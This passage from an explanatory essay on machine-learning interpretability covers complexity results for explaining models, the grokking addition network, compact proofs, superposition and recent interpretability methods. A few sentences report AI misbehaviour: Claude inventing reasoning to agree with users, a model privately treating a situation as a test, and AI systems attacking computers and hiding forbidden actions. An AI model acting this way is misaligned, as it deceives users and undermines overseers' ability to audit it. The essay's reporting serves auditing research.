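The layout may also have affected the results. Following a tree diagram requires comparing numbers, while the worksheets required multiplying decimals, so easier arithmetic may explain part of the tree's lead. The regression and the network had nearly the same worksheet, which may be why running them was about equally hard. In 2011, Allahyari and Lavesson found that people considered decision trees easier to understand than sets of rules. Since a tree can be rewritten as rules, this preference may also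 depend more on presentation than on content.

Slack and colleagues cite six studies by Lage and colleagues, with 150 people each, in which people applied and checked sets of if-then rules. More complex rules took people longer, but the studies found no significant effect on accuracy. In another project, Lage and colleagues used people's responses to choose decision trees that were accurate and easy to use. The best measure of ease differed between data sets and could be the number of nodes or the average path length. This is a reason to be cautious about ranking models by any single number, including decision complexity.

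Being able to follow a model's process doesn't necessarily help people notice its mistakes. In experiments first presented in 2017 as *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed some people a model's internal calculations and hid them from others. People who saw the calculations of a model with few inputs were better at predicting its output. But seeing the calculations made people worse at noticing a model's large mistakes, possibly because they had too much information to deal with.

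These tasks were all artificial. A tenant who runs the rent formula knows that a larger flat should cost more and may catch a mistake that nobody would catch in a model with inputs called a, b and c. Slack and colleagues treat their tasks as a minimum requirement. People must be able to run a model and predict the effect of a small change before they can use the model as its own explanation, but even then they may not understand it.

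### Questions about a single output

Computers can run all of these models easily. The digit network described earlier needs about 100,000 multiplications, which take an ordinary computer well under a second. Summarising what a model would do with other inputs is much harder. If each of the network's 784 input pixels can be only black or white, there are 2^784 possible images.

Barceló and colleagues use this difficulty to compare types of model. They call one type more interpretable than another, for a given question, if answering the question is a strictly easier computational problem. Their models have yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output, and they ask three main questions:

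- **Smallest change:** What is the smallest number of inputs that have to change to flip the output?
- **Smallest guarantee:** What is the smallest set of inputs that settles the output, whatever the values of the rest?
- **Count:** If some inputs are fixed, how many ways of filling in the others give a "yes"?

Suppose a lender approves a loan if the following total is at least zero, where each input is 1 for yes and 0 for no:

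total = 3 × job + 2 × savings + 2 × guarantor − 3 × arrears − 4

An applicant with a job and arrears, but no savings or guarantor, scores 3 − 3 − 4 = −4 and is rejected. Clearing the arrears would add 3 points, and savings or a guarantor would add 2 each. No single change adds the 4 points needed, but clearing the arrears and finding a guarantor adds 5, so the smallest change that works involves two inputs. Contributions in a linear model add up, so no two changes can add more than the two largest. Ranking the changes by size, as described earlier, therefore always works for such a model.

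Ranking the inputs also gives the smallest set of facts that guarantees the output. An applicant with a job, savings, a guarantor and no arrears has a total of 3. Her job, savings and lack of arrears guarantee approval, because the total would still be 1 without the guarantor. No two facts are enough, because even the two that matter most, the job and the lack of arrears, leave a total of −1 if she has no savings or guarantor.

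For a decision tree, a computer can find the smallest change that reverses the output by checking each end point with the opposite output and counting how many answers on the path to it would have to change. Finding the smallest set of conditions that guarantees the output is harder, because the number of sets to consider can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Izza and colleagues' method of dropping one condition at a time is fast, but there may be a smaller set than the one it finds, even when no more conditions can be dropped.

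The table shows the results, including those for the simpler task of checking whether a given set of inputs is a guarantee:

| Question | Decision tree | Linear model | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | Quick | Quick | NP-complete |
| Check a guarantee | Quick | Quick | coNP-complete |
| Smallest guarantee | NP-complete | Quick | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Count | Quick | #P-complete | #P-complete |

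"Quick" means polynomial time, so the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. For an NP-complete question, a computer can quickly check a proposed solution but has no known quick way to find one. For a coNP-complete question, it can quickly check a counterexample. Σ₂ᵖ-complete questions are probably harder still, because checking each candidate solution is also hard. Answering a #P-complete question means counting the solutions, which is at least as hard as finding out whether one exists.

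Networks are hard to explain because their units can act as logic gates. If x1 and x2 are each 0 or 1, then max(0, 1 − x1) is 1 exactly when x1 is 0, and max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) is 1 exactly when both are 1. A network built from such units can represent any logical formula. Checking whether the network outputs "no" for every input requires determining whether the formula can ever be true, which is a standard hard problem in computer science.

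Exact counting is generally no easier for a linear model than for a network. For a linear model, though, a computer can quickly get a good estimate of the count, which is impossible for networks under standard assumptions. It can also count exactly and quickly if the coefficients are small whole numbers, as in a scoring system. The stroke score CHADS₂, for example, has five yes-or-no inputs and so 32 combinations, but only seven possible totals. A computer can keep one count for each total and update these counts as it adds each input. This method shows that 12 of the 32 combinations reach at least 4 points. With 50 inputs worth one or two points each, there are over a quadrillion combinations, but the computer would need at most 101 counts.

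The theorems show that trees and linear models are easier to explain than networks on most questions, which matches people's beliefs about them. Neither trees nor linear models are easier overall, because each is easier than the other on one question. In Slack and colleagues' experiment, trees did much better than linear models. This doesn't contradict the theorems, because they describe how the work grows as models get larger, and the experiment used only very small models. With five yes-or-no inputs there are only 32 combinations, and a computer can try them all whatever the model.

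### Deeper networks

The questions are already hard to answer for networks with a few layers, so the classes in the table don't separate shallow networks from deep ones. Barceló and colleagues therefore used parameterized complexity, which studies how the amount of computation grows when one number in the question, k, is small.

Their two introductory examples concern a group of people, some of whom know each other. The first problem is to choose k people so that every pair of acquaintances includes at least one of them. The number of steps needed is about 2^k times the size of the data. For k = 10, 2^k is about a thousand, however large the group is. The second problem, clique, is to find k people who all know each other. Trying every set of ten people out of 1,000 takes more than 10^23 attempts, and most researchers believe that no method can make the explosive growth in the number of steps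 depend on k alone.

Researchers sort problems like clique into levels called the W-hierarchy. Barceló and colleagues use a related hierarchy based on circuits of majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. They prove that finding the smallest change for a deeper network belongs to a higher level. For every positive whole number t, this problem is strictly easier for networks with 3t + 3 layers than for networks with 9t + 27 layers.

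The smallest example compares 6 layers with 36, so the theorem does not show that networks with 7, or even 20, layers are harder to explain than those with 6. It also covers only networks whose weights have few digits relative to the number of neurons, and it assumes that each level of the series is harder than the one below. It supports the belief that depth makes explanation harder, but only for large differences in depth and for this one question.

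### Questions about the whole model

Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, studied whole-model versions of these questions. For instance, they looked for the smallest set of input features that determines the model's output in every case.

An explanation can be the smallest set of input features that guarantees a model's output. For linear models, finding one set that works for every output is harder than finding a set for a single output: the problem goes from solvable in polynomial time to coNP-complete. For trees and networks it is easier, going from NP-complete to solvable in polynomial time for trees and from Σ₂ᵖ-complete to coNP-complete for networks.

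A single output can have a very large number of equally short explanations. Suppose an alarm rings if at least six of eleven sensors detect smoke. If all eleven detect smoke, any six of them are enough to guarantee the alarm, so there are 462 equally short explanations for why it rang. But only the full set of eleven sensors determines in every case whether the alarm rings.

Bassan and colleagues prove that every model has exactly one whole-model set of inputs from which nothing can be removed. A computer can therefore find the smallest set by checking each input once, in any order, and dropping those that aren't needed. For a network, each check is hard, but verification software can sometimes do it. Finding the smallest set of inputs that guarantees a single output may require an exponential number of such checks.

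Linear models are harder to explain as a whole because the effect of an input on a yes-or-no decision depends on how close the total is to the threshold. Suppose a lender awards 15, 22, 38, 41 and 57 points for five facts and 1 point for a sixth, and approves anyone with at least 100 points. The sixth fact matters only if the points for some of the other five add up to exactly 99. No combination does, since the closest totals are 98 and 101, so the lender could stop asking about the sixth fact. But if the 41 were a 42, 57 + 42 would be 99, and the sixth fact would decide some applications.

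Someone can read every coefficient of a linear model and still not know which inputs ever affect a decision. Working that out can require solving the subset-sum problem, which means finding numbers in a list that add up to a given total. This takes a minute or two by hand with five numbers, but 50 numbers have over a quadrillion combinations.

Linear models fall into the same complexity class as neural networks for four of the five whole-model questions that Bassan and colleagues studied. The exception is whether an input is necessary in every case, which is quick to answer for linear models and decision trees but not for neural networks.

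This limits the claim that linear models are easy to explain, but only for models that turn a total into a yes or no. In the rent formula, where the output is the total itself, every input with a nonzero coefficient affects the prediction. The subset-sum problem is also quick to solve when the points are small whole numbers, for the same reason that counting is quick for CHADS₂.

### Combining simple models

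An ensemble, such as a random forest, combines the outputs of several models, usually by an ordinary or weighted vote. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) prove in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* that ensembles of trees and ensembles of linear models fall into the same classes as networks on every question in the table above. Computing exact SHAP values is quick for a single tree but at least as hard as counting for a forest, even if the inputs are independent.

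Making the individual models smaller does not help in general, because the difficulty comes from combining their votes. The questions remain hard even if no model in the ensemble exceeds a fixed size, as long as the ensemble can contain many models.

Combining just two linear models is enough to make it hard to find the smallest change that would alter the output, or to check a guarantee. Suppose one model gives "yes" if an applicant has at least 99 points, another gives "yes" if she has at most 99, and the lender requires both. Each model is trivial to explain, but the applicant now needs exactly 99 points, so finding out whether any change would get her approved means solving the subset-sum problem. If the lender used only the first model, every extra point would help, so she could start with the change that adds the most. That approach can fail when both models must give "yes", because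 a change that brings her closer to 99 points on one side may also take her past it.

The proof that finding the smallest guarantee is as hard for an ensemble as for a network uses five linear models. The proof for exact counting needs only one, because counting is already hard for a single linear model.

Ensembles with few trees are much easier to analyse. If an ensemble has three trees with 64 end points each, there are 64 × 64 × 64 = 262,144 ways to pick one end point from each tree. Each combination fixes all three votes, and a computer can check every combination. With 500 such trees, there would be about 10^903 combinations. When the number of trees is fixed, this method quickly answers every question in the table except finding the smallest guarantee, which is NP-complete even for a single tree.

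Bassan and colleagues conclude that a computer can explain a few deep trees more easily than many shallow ones. Deep trees may not suit a human reader, who has to follow their long paths. Some models made of many small trees are also easy for a computer to explain. In an explainable boosting machine without pair terms, the trees combine into one curve per input. With yes-or-no inputs, each curve amounts to a single coefficient, so a computer can find the smallest change that alters the prediction by ranking the inputs, as in a linear model.

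### What the theorems assume

The labels in the table, such as "NP-complete", don't depend on any unproven assumption, but the conclusion that no quick method exists does. For finding the smallest change in a network, the assumption is that P ≠ NP. If P = NP, the theorem would no longer separate networks from trees or linear models on this question.

The claim that finding the smallest guarantee is harder for networks than for trees requires a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, namely that some problems in Σ₂ᵖ lie outside NP. The claim that counting is easier for trees requires a weaker assumption than P ≠ NP, because exact counting might be hard even if P = NP.

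In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted another well-known assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). 3-SAT is the problem of finding true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving up to three of the variables. Under ETH, any method for solving it takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a method, found by one of the company's AI models, that takes fewer steps than this for any c above zero, once n is large enough.

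The refutation does not settle whether P = NP. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) reports that the exponent in the new algorithms' running time is of the order of n × log log n / √(log n). This grows more slowly than n but faster than n^0.99, so the algorithms are still very far from polynomial time. The paper also shows that many results based on ETH still hold in a slightly weaker form if researchers replace ETH with an older hypothesis from 1990.

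The depth result doesn't use ETH either, but the two are connected. Chen and Grohe (2006), in *An Isomorphism between Subexponential and Parameterized Complexity Theory*, describe how 3-SAT corresponds to a class of problems just below the first level of the W-hierarchy. The new algorithms show that the problems in this lower class are tractable when k is small, but they don't show this for clique, which belongs to the first level. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, still assumes that clique is hard and uses this to recover many results that had depended on ETH.

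The depth result assumes that the levels of the majority-gate series differ from one another. The refutation does not show that any two of them coincide, but it removes one argument for thinking that such problems are hard, since ETH implied that clique is hard. This matters more directly for ensembles of trees, because the proof that the work for a forest can't be confined to a factor depending only on the number of trees assumes that clique is hard.

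The theorems about linear models are also unaffected. Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the new algorithm doesn't help with subset sum, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. The best methods for subset sum still take roughly 2^(n/2) steps.

The refutation also has no practical use yet for explaining models. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

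## Can the process of a trained network be described more briefly?

The trace of a large network is far too long to read, but a long process can have a short description. "Add up the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000" describes 999 additions in one line. Researchers have found descriptions nearly as concise for a few very small networks. For large networks they have found only partial descriptions, often of a single output, and they disagree about whether a complete short description exists.

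### Why a short description may not exist

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) say that under 100 lines of code can define and train a network that learns to recognise objects. The trained network has millions of weights, and they know of nobody who can explain how it tells a cat from a dog except by pointing to the weights and the arithmetic.

They compare tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody knows a comparably short set for Go. They think the rules for playing Go well have a long tail, so a player who has learned any small number of them still has a lot to gain from the rest.

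In their view, recognising objects is more like Go, because the world is full of facts that don't follow from one another. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, and children and clowns often hold them. A system with human-like knowledge has to store such facts somewhere, and changing the notation doesn't remove them. As of 2019, researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, below about 100,000 parameters. People found the compressed networks no easier to read.

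Hendrycks and Hiscott make a similar argument about current models in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while a paragraph takes up less than a kilobyte. They reason that if a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, a far smaller model could probably have done the same job.

Almost no terabyte-sized set of weights can have a one-kilobyte description of its own, because there are far more sets than descriptions. A kilobyte is 8,000 binary digits, so at most 2^8,000 different texts have that length. A terabyte is 8 trillion binary digits, which allows 2^8,000,000,000,000 different sets of weights. But training doesn't pick weights purely at random, and the sets it produces could be among the rare exceptions.

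A description can always be shortened by leaving things out, but this makes it less accurate. The rule "add -ed" gives the past tense of most English verbs but also produces "goed" and "taked". Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that much of a model's complexity serves cases where no simple rule gives the right answer, and that safety risks often arise in those cases. Someone trying to rule out a dangerous output therefore can't rely on a description that omits those cases.

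These arguments are stronger against a description the length of a paragraph than against one the length of a book. For example, the rule for the past tense fails for some 200 irregular verbs, but the rule plus a list of those verbs is still much shorter than a table of every verb. The size of a network is also a poor guide to how long its description must be, because training may need many more parameters than the finished process does. One network described below has about 226,000 parameters and does a task that a programmer can write in one line.

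Lillicrap and Kording themselves accept that someone may find an "intermediate language" for trained networks. They say we would recognise it because programmers could use it to write a powerful network directly, without training one.

### Why one may exist

The case for a short description starts from the fact that networks generalise, meaning they give good answers for inputs that were not in their training data. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network can generalise only to the extent that training has captured regularities in the data, and regularities make compression possible. A network trained on random labels may memorise them, but it does not learn to generalise because the labels have no regularities to capture.

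Such a description would belong to the middle of Marr's three levels, the algorithm, which is below the goal and above the implementation. Two people multiplying 23 by 4 have the same goal but may use different algorithms. One may add 23 four times, while the other works out 20 × 4 and 3 × 4 and adds the results. Either could work with a pen or an abacus, which changes only the implementation. An account of a network's algorithm could be shorter than its trace because it would leave out implementation details, just as instructions for long multiplication don't describe the writing materials.

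Generalisation shows that a network contains some structure, but not that people could understand it. A network might rely on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, which affect its outputs but can't be translated into human terms. They call the opposite view the principle of explanatory optimism. The strong form is that people can understand everything important for the behaviour of a suitable class of intelligent systems, given enough time, good explanations and aids such as external memory. The weak form is that they can understand most of it.

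They present this as a conjecture and offer no arguments for it. They also leave open which class of systems it covers and how to measure "most". But they think that mechanistic interpretability depends on at least the weak form, and that researchers should reconsider the whole effort if someone disproves that form.

Explanatory optimism also sets no limit on the length of an explanation. A person might need a thousand pages to understand a model, in which case the optimists would be right and so would Hendrycks and Hiscott about the paragraph. The acceptable length depends on the purpose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote a maxim that one can only interpret a network "at a given scale of precision", and guaranteeing that a model is safe takes more precision than nudging its behaviour. It therefore helps to know how much accuracy a description loses as it gets shorter, which researchers can measure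 in small networks.

### A network that adds by rotating

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out the algorithm that a small transformer uses. Transformers are the type of network behind most language models. They had trained this one to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. For 100 and 50, the answer is 150 − 113 = 37.

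The network's algorithm uses angles. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is 270 degrees and 7 is 210. Together they make 480 degrees, which is a full turn plus 120 degrees, or 4 o'clock. The network does the equivalent for 113 numbers:

1. It converts the two numbers, a and b, into the sines and cosines of the angles w × a and w × b, where w is a whole multiple of 360/113 degrees.
2. It combines these into the sine and cosine of w × (a + b), using rules from school trigonometry such as cos(x + y) = cos x × cos y − sin x × sin y.
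3. It gives each possible answer c the score cos(w × (a + b − c)). A cosine is largest, at 1, when the angle is a whole number of turns, and that happens only for the right answer.

On the 12-hour clock, the answer 4 would score 1, the answer 5 about 0.87 and the answer 10, on the opposite side, −1.

The network does this for five values of w, called key frequencies, and adds up the scores. A single value would leave some wrong answers nearly tied with the right one. With w = 14 × 360/113 degrees, for example, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, while the right one scores 1. If all five values count equally, the same wrong answer scores about 1.4 and the right one scores 5.

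This account replaces about 226,000 parameters with three steps and five frequencies. To test it, Nanda and colleagues altered the network and measured its loss, which rises as the network assigns less probability to the right answers. Short trigonometric formulas closely matched 433 of the 512 neurons in the middle layer. Replacing those neurons' values with the formulas raised the loss by only 3% and did not change the accuracy. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the loss significantly, and keeping only those five lowered it by 70%.

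The last result is good evidence that the network uses the five frequencies to add, but it also shows that the account isn't an exact description, since it does the task better than the network. The account leaves out the other 79 neurons and about 5% of the variation in the output scores. These omissions don't matter for addition, but similar ones might matter in a model with rare, dangerous outputs.

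Knowing the task would not have been enough to find this algorithm. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that networks without attention can do the same kind of addition without trigonometric rules. But *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the trigonometric method in an image generator that had learned to add numbers shown as pictures. The method is therefore not limited to one small transformer, though the two models learned nearly the same task.

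### When the shorter process appears

The addition network did not start with this algorithm. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all of these right but failed on the rest. It got nearly all the others right only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed jump in accuracy "grokking".

The change inside the network was more gradual. During the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training sums. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, the trigonometric mechanism formed, although the network still failed on new sums. By pass 14,000, the memorised answers had largely gone, and accuracy on new sums had jumped.

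*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a network's internal complexity typically falls when grokking occurs, which fits the argument that generalising and compressing go together. One measure of complexity is minimum description length, roughly the size of the shortest file that could reproduce the network.

However, the compression depended on the training procedure. Nanda and colleagues used weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training and so favours solutions with smaller weights. Without weight decay or a similar constraint, their networks never grokked. A network can also give good answers while keeping many memorised cases alongside a general method, as the addition network did for part of its training.

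### Measuring an explanation by the proof it allows

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) found a way to measure what is lost when an account is shortened. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers, each between 0 and 63. Each network has 8,320 parameters but follows a simple algorithm, paying more attention to larger numbers and copying the one it attends to most. On average, 50 gets about 3.4 times as much attention as 49, and so about 41 times as much as 47.

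A good explanation should make it easier to prove things about a network. Without one, proving how accurate these networks are requires running them on all 64 × 64 × 64 × 64, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. With the explanation, a computer can check many inputs together. For example, if a network picks out 50 when the smaller numbers are as distracting as possible, it will also do so when they are less distracting.

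The proof has to assume the worst about anything the explanation doesn't cover. The result is a guaranteed minimum accuracy, and the length of the proof is roughly the number of operations the computer needs to calculate it:

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Split the network into its three main paths | about 34 million | 95.3% |
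| Also use how attention grows with the number | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of combining worst cases | about 2 million | 34.9% |

The networks' real accuracy is 99.9% throughout, so the guaranteed accuracy falls only because the shorter proofs leave more out. The first step makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the guarantee by less than 5 percentage points. Making the proof another 16 times shorter lowers the guarantee by 25 points. Some of the other short proofs guarantee an accuracy of practically zero.

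Proofs of similar length also gave better guarantees for networks that fitted the explanation more closely. The weak guarantees are therefore partly due to inaccuracies in the explanation, not only to brevity. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a companion paper by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, recommends such proofs as a general test of mechanistic explanations because they favour explanations that are both accurate and simple.

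The main obstacle was that small errors accumulated. Suppose a calculation has 100 unexplained errors, each 0.01 or −0.01. If they are independent, they mostly cancel, and their sum is typically about 0.1. But a proof that uses no information about their signs has to allow for a sum of 1. When Gross and colleagues approximated several tables of weights separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless.

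Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases there is no short, readable reason why such errors stay small. This makes the worry about lost details more precise. A one-sentence explanation may be right about nearly every input, but proving it may require the details it left out. Even for these tiny one-layer networks, the short proofs take about 250 operations per parameter. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might estimate typical errors instead of proving worst-case guarantees.

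### Superposition

In larger networks, researchers first have to find the right units to describe, because many neurons seem to respond to unrelated things. The best-known example is a neuron in an image-recognition network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation has been superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several of them.

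For example, two neurons can record whether a text is in French, mentions food or contains code:

| Feature present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| French | 1 | 0 |
| Food | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Code | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To check for a feature, the next layer multiplies the neurons' values by the numbers in that feature's row, adds the results and replaces a negative total with zero. If only French is present, the check for French gives 1, and the checks for food and code give −0.5, which becomes 0. If French and food are both present, the neurons' values are 0.5 and 0.87, and the checks for French and food each give about 0.5 instead of 1. The scheme works well as long as the features rarely occur together, but neither neuron has a meaning of its own.

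If networks work this way, a list of what each neuron does is the wrong description. A common remedy is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the neurons' values as a combination of a few features from a long list. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that this method builds in a theory, because it assumes that features add up and that few are active at once. The combination also only approximates the neurons' values, so the explanation omits whatever it fails to reproduce.

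### Tracing single answers in Claude

In 2025, Anthropic used related tools to trace how its language model Claude produces particular answers. According to IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*, the study found that Claude plans ahead to make a poem rhyme and sometimes invents reasoning to agree with a user.

A replacement model substitutes a large set of learned, more readable features for the original neurons. For a given prompt, an attribution graph shows how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output. For a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph led from "Dallas" through features for Texas to "Austin". Swapping the Texas features for California ones made the model answer "Sacramento", which is strong evidence that it had used the intermediate step of identifying the state.

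The replacement model does not calculate exactly what Claude does, so the graph for each prompt includes error terms, which make up the difference without explaining it. The graph also takes the attention pattern as given, as Golden's linear maps do, so it can't explain why the model drew on one word rather than another. The researchers got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours of human work.

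An attribution graph gives a shorter description of the computation for one input, whereas the trigonometric account of the addition network covers every input. The graph for the Dallas question doesn't show whether Claude uses the same steps for a question about Lyon, or for a longer question about Dallas. A collection of such graphs may reveal patterns, but nobody has combined them into a description of the whole model.

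### Are single neurons readable after all?

Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, disputes the need for a replacement model. In the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), he argues that he and others misread the classic evidence for superposition. The last layer of InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, had almost no neurons that people could interpret. He retrained the network with later design improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer are now easy to interpret.

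He also estimates that in Qwen3-32B, a language model with about 32 billion parameters, roughly 90% of neurons have one main job (counting a neuron's positive and negative values separately). Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In a 2023 project at OpenAI, about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the measure that gave the highest share.

In his account, many neurons that appear to combine unrelated functions developed them from a single one. During training, for example, a neuron that responded to "iy" came to respond to "diy" and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think the combination was arbitrary.

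Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the audits preliminary. The percentages also depend on how weak a response can be and still count, and on what counts as one job. But *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives some independent support. Single neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages did, though usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adjusting a model's behaviour through single neurons worked about as well as trained methods.

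If this holds up, researchers can study the model itself, without the errors that a replacement model introduces. The description would still be long, because Qwen3-32B has well over a million neurons, and one line for each would fill more than 20,000 pages at 50 lines a page. Such a list would also leave out the actual process, which is how the neurons work together. For example, the label "responds to Texas" doesn't explain how the model gets from Dallas to Austin.

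### Turning internal values into words

Other recent methods translate only parts of the process. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that starts from an activation, the list of numbers that a model holds at one point in its calculation. One copy of the model learns to describe the activation in words, and another learns to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction.

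A short text replaces a long list of numbers, and the reconstruction error indicates how much the text missed. But the training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or readable, so the two copies could in principle end up with wording that works as a code between them and misleads a human reader. The researchers therefore checked important findings by other methods. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model treated a situation as a test without mentioning this in its output.

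The Jacobian lens, another Anthropic method, also shows which concepts a model represents partway through a calculation. It uses one table of numbers per layer, which averages how small changes at that layer affect later results. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that some positions in a text add enough noise to spoil the average. Their improved version sorts activations into groups, fits a table to each group and mostly discards the groups that give poor results. It finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably, but a single table per layer still can't capture all the differences between texts.

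Both methods describe what a model represents at a given moment but leave out the calculation that produced it. In the Dallas example, they might reveal "Texas" halfway through, but not the steps that led there. That may still be enough for an auditor who only wants to know whether the model represents its situation as a test.

### The dispute over full reverse-engineering

Hendrycks and Hiscott think the field's record justifies spending less on it. In one example, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, that seemed to handle a particular task. When the task's format changed slightly, those parts explained the model's performance less well. Sparse autoencoders later did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. Their AI Frontiers essay calls the returns "roughly nonexistent" and recommends studying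 patterns across many neurons, much as meteorologists study weather without tracking molecules. The essay is not neutral, since it mentions its own side's work on this alternative.

The 2026 results make "roughly nonexistent" hard to defend, since auditors have used interpretability to find behaviour that a model's outputs didn't reveal. They are much weaker evidence against the essay's main argument, because none of them is a complete, short account of a large model.

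The laboratories have also moved away from that goal. In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring the results. Nanda had earlier reverse-engineered the addition network, and in 2023 he and his co-authors warned that the work took a lot of manual effort and would have to be automated for larger models.

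Anthropic's team followed a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to aim mainly to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. It now favours work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with research that describes models at different levels of abstraction. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so their written output may reveal less. Another is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out why.

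Lindsey attributes the change to the urgency of these problems, not to a finding that full understanding is impossible. Cammarata has become more optimistic and proposes using large numbers of AI agents to test explanations of neurons and circuits. Agents could greatly reduce the hours people spend on each explanation, but people would still have to read the result, and nobody yet knows how long a complete explanation would be.

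## Do models that can be explained in full predict less well?

A developer who wants a full explanation can use a readable model, such as a rule list or an additive model, instead of a network. For data in tables, with one row per patient or loan and one column per input, this often reduces accuracy only slightly and sometimes not at all, although many people assume that a readable model must be less accurate. The loss of accuracy depends on the table, the readable model chosen and how much work goes into preparing the inputs.

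### Where the claim comes from

In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman argued that simple, readable models generally predict less accurately than complex ones. The claim later spread as a chart in which the types of model that are easier to explain are less accurate. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, published the best-known version in 2016, when it announced a programme on explainable AI.

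Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that the chart "was not generated by any data". Its axes have no units, and nobody ran the experiment it seems to show. She also doubts that a fair experiment would produce the pattern it shows. Comparing a decision-tree program from 1984 with a deep network from 2018 could produce it, but this would mostly measure 34 years of progress.

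The claim still appears in papers on other subjects. Koshiyama, Kazim and colleagues (2024), in *Towards algorithm auditing*, list it among the trade-offs an auditor should expect. *The dual quest for interpretability and performance in credit scoring* (2025) describes banks as having to choose between readable logistic regressions and more accurate collections of trees. *Stop Ordering Machine Learning Algorithms by Their Explainability!* calls the true extent of the trade-off unclear and sets out to measure it with a user study of five algorithms on four data sets.

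### Fitting old cases and predicting new ones

The argument for a trade-off starts from the fact that if a larger family of models includes every model in a simple family, the best model in the larger family must fit the training data at least as well as the best simple one. For example, a straight line is a cubic curve in which the square and cube of the input have coefficients of zero, so the best cubic curve fits the training data at least as well as the best line.

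Angelino and colleagues' program fits the training data less closely than it could, to keep its rule lists short. Rudin explains that with a penalty of 0.01 per rule, the program adds a rule only if the rule reduces the training error by at least one percentage point.

However, people want predictions for new cases, and there the larger family can do worse. Suppose the typical rent of a flat is 200 + 12 × area, and actual rents are 40 euros above or below this for reasons that aren't in the data. Four flats of 40, 50, 60 and 70 square metres rent for 720, 760, 960 and 1,000 euros. Least squares gives the line 288 + 10.4 × area, which misses these rents by 16 to 48 euros. A cubic curve goes exactly through all four. For other flats, the two models predict:

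| Area | Typical rent | Straight line | Cubic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 740 | 756 | 700 |
| 65 | 980 | 964 | 1,020 |
| 80 | 1,160 | 1,120 | 560 |

The curve has no error on the training data but is further off on all three new flats. It predicts a lower rent for 80 square metres than for 40. This is overfitting, where a model reproduces chance variation in the training data as if it were a pattern.

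With thousands of flats of each size, the random 40 euros would average out, and the cubic curve would come very close to the true line. If rents followed a curve instead, no amount of data would make the straight line fit them. So a complex model can help most when there are many cases and the true pattern is complicated.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, use a standard guarantee that puts numbers on the risk of overfitting. Suppose a program picks one of N possible models using n training cases. With a probability of at least 1 − ε, the model's error rate on new cases exceeds its error rate on the training data by no more than

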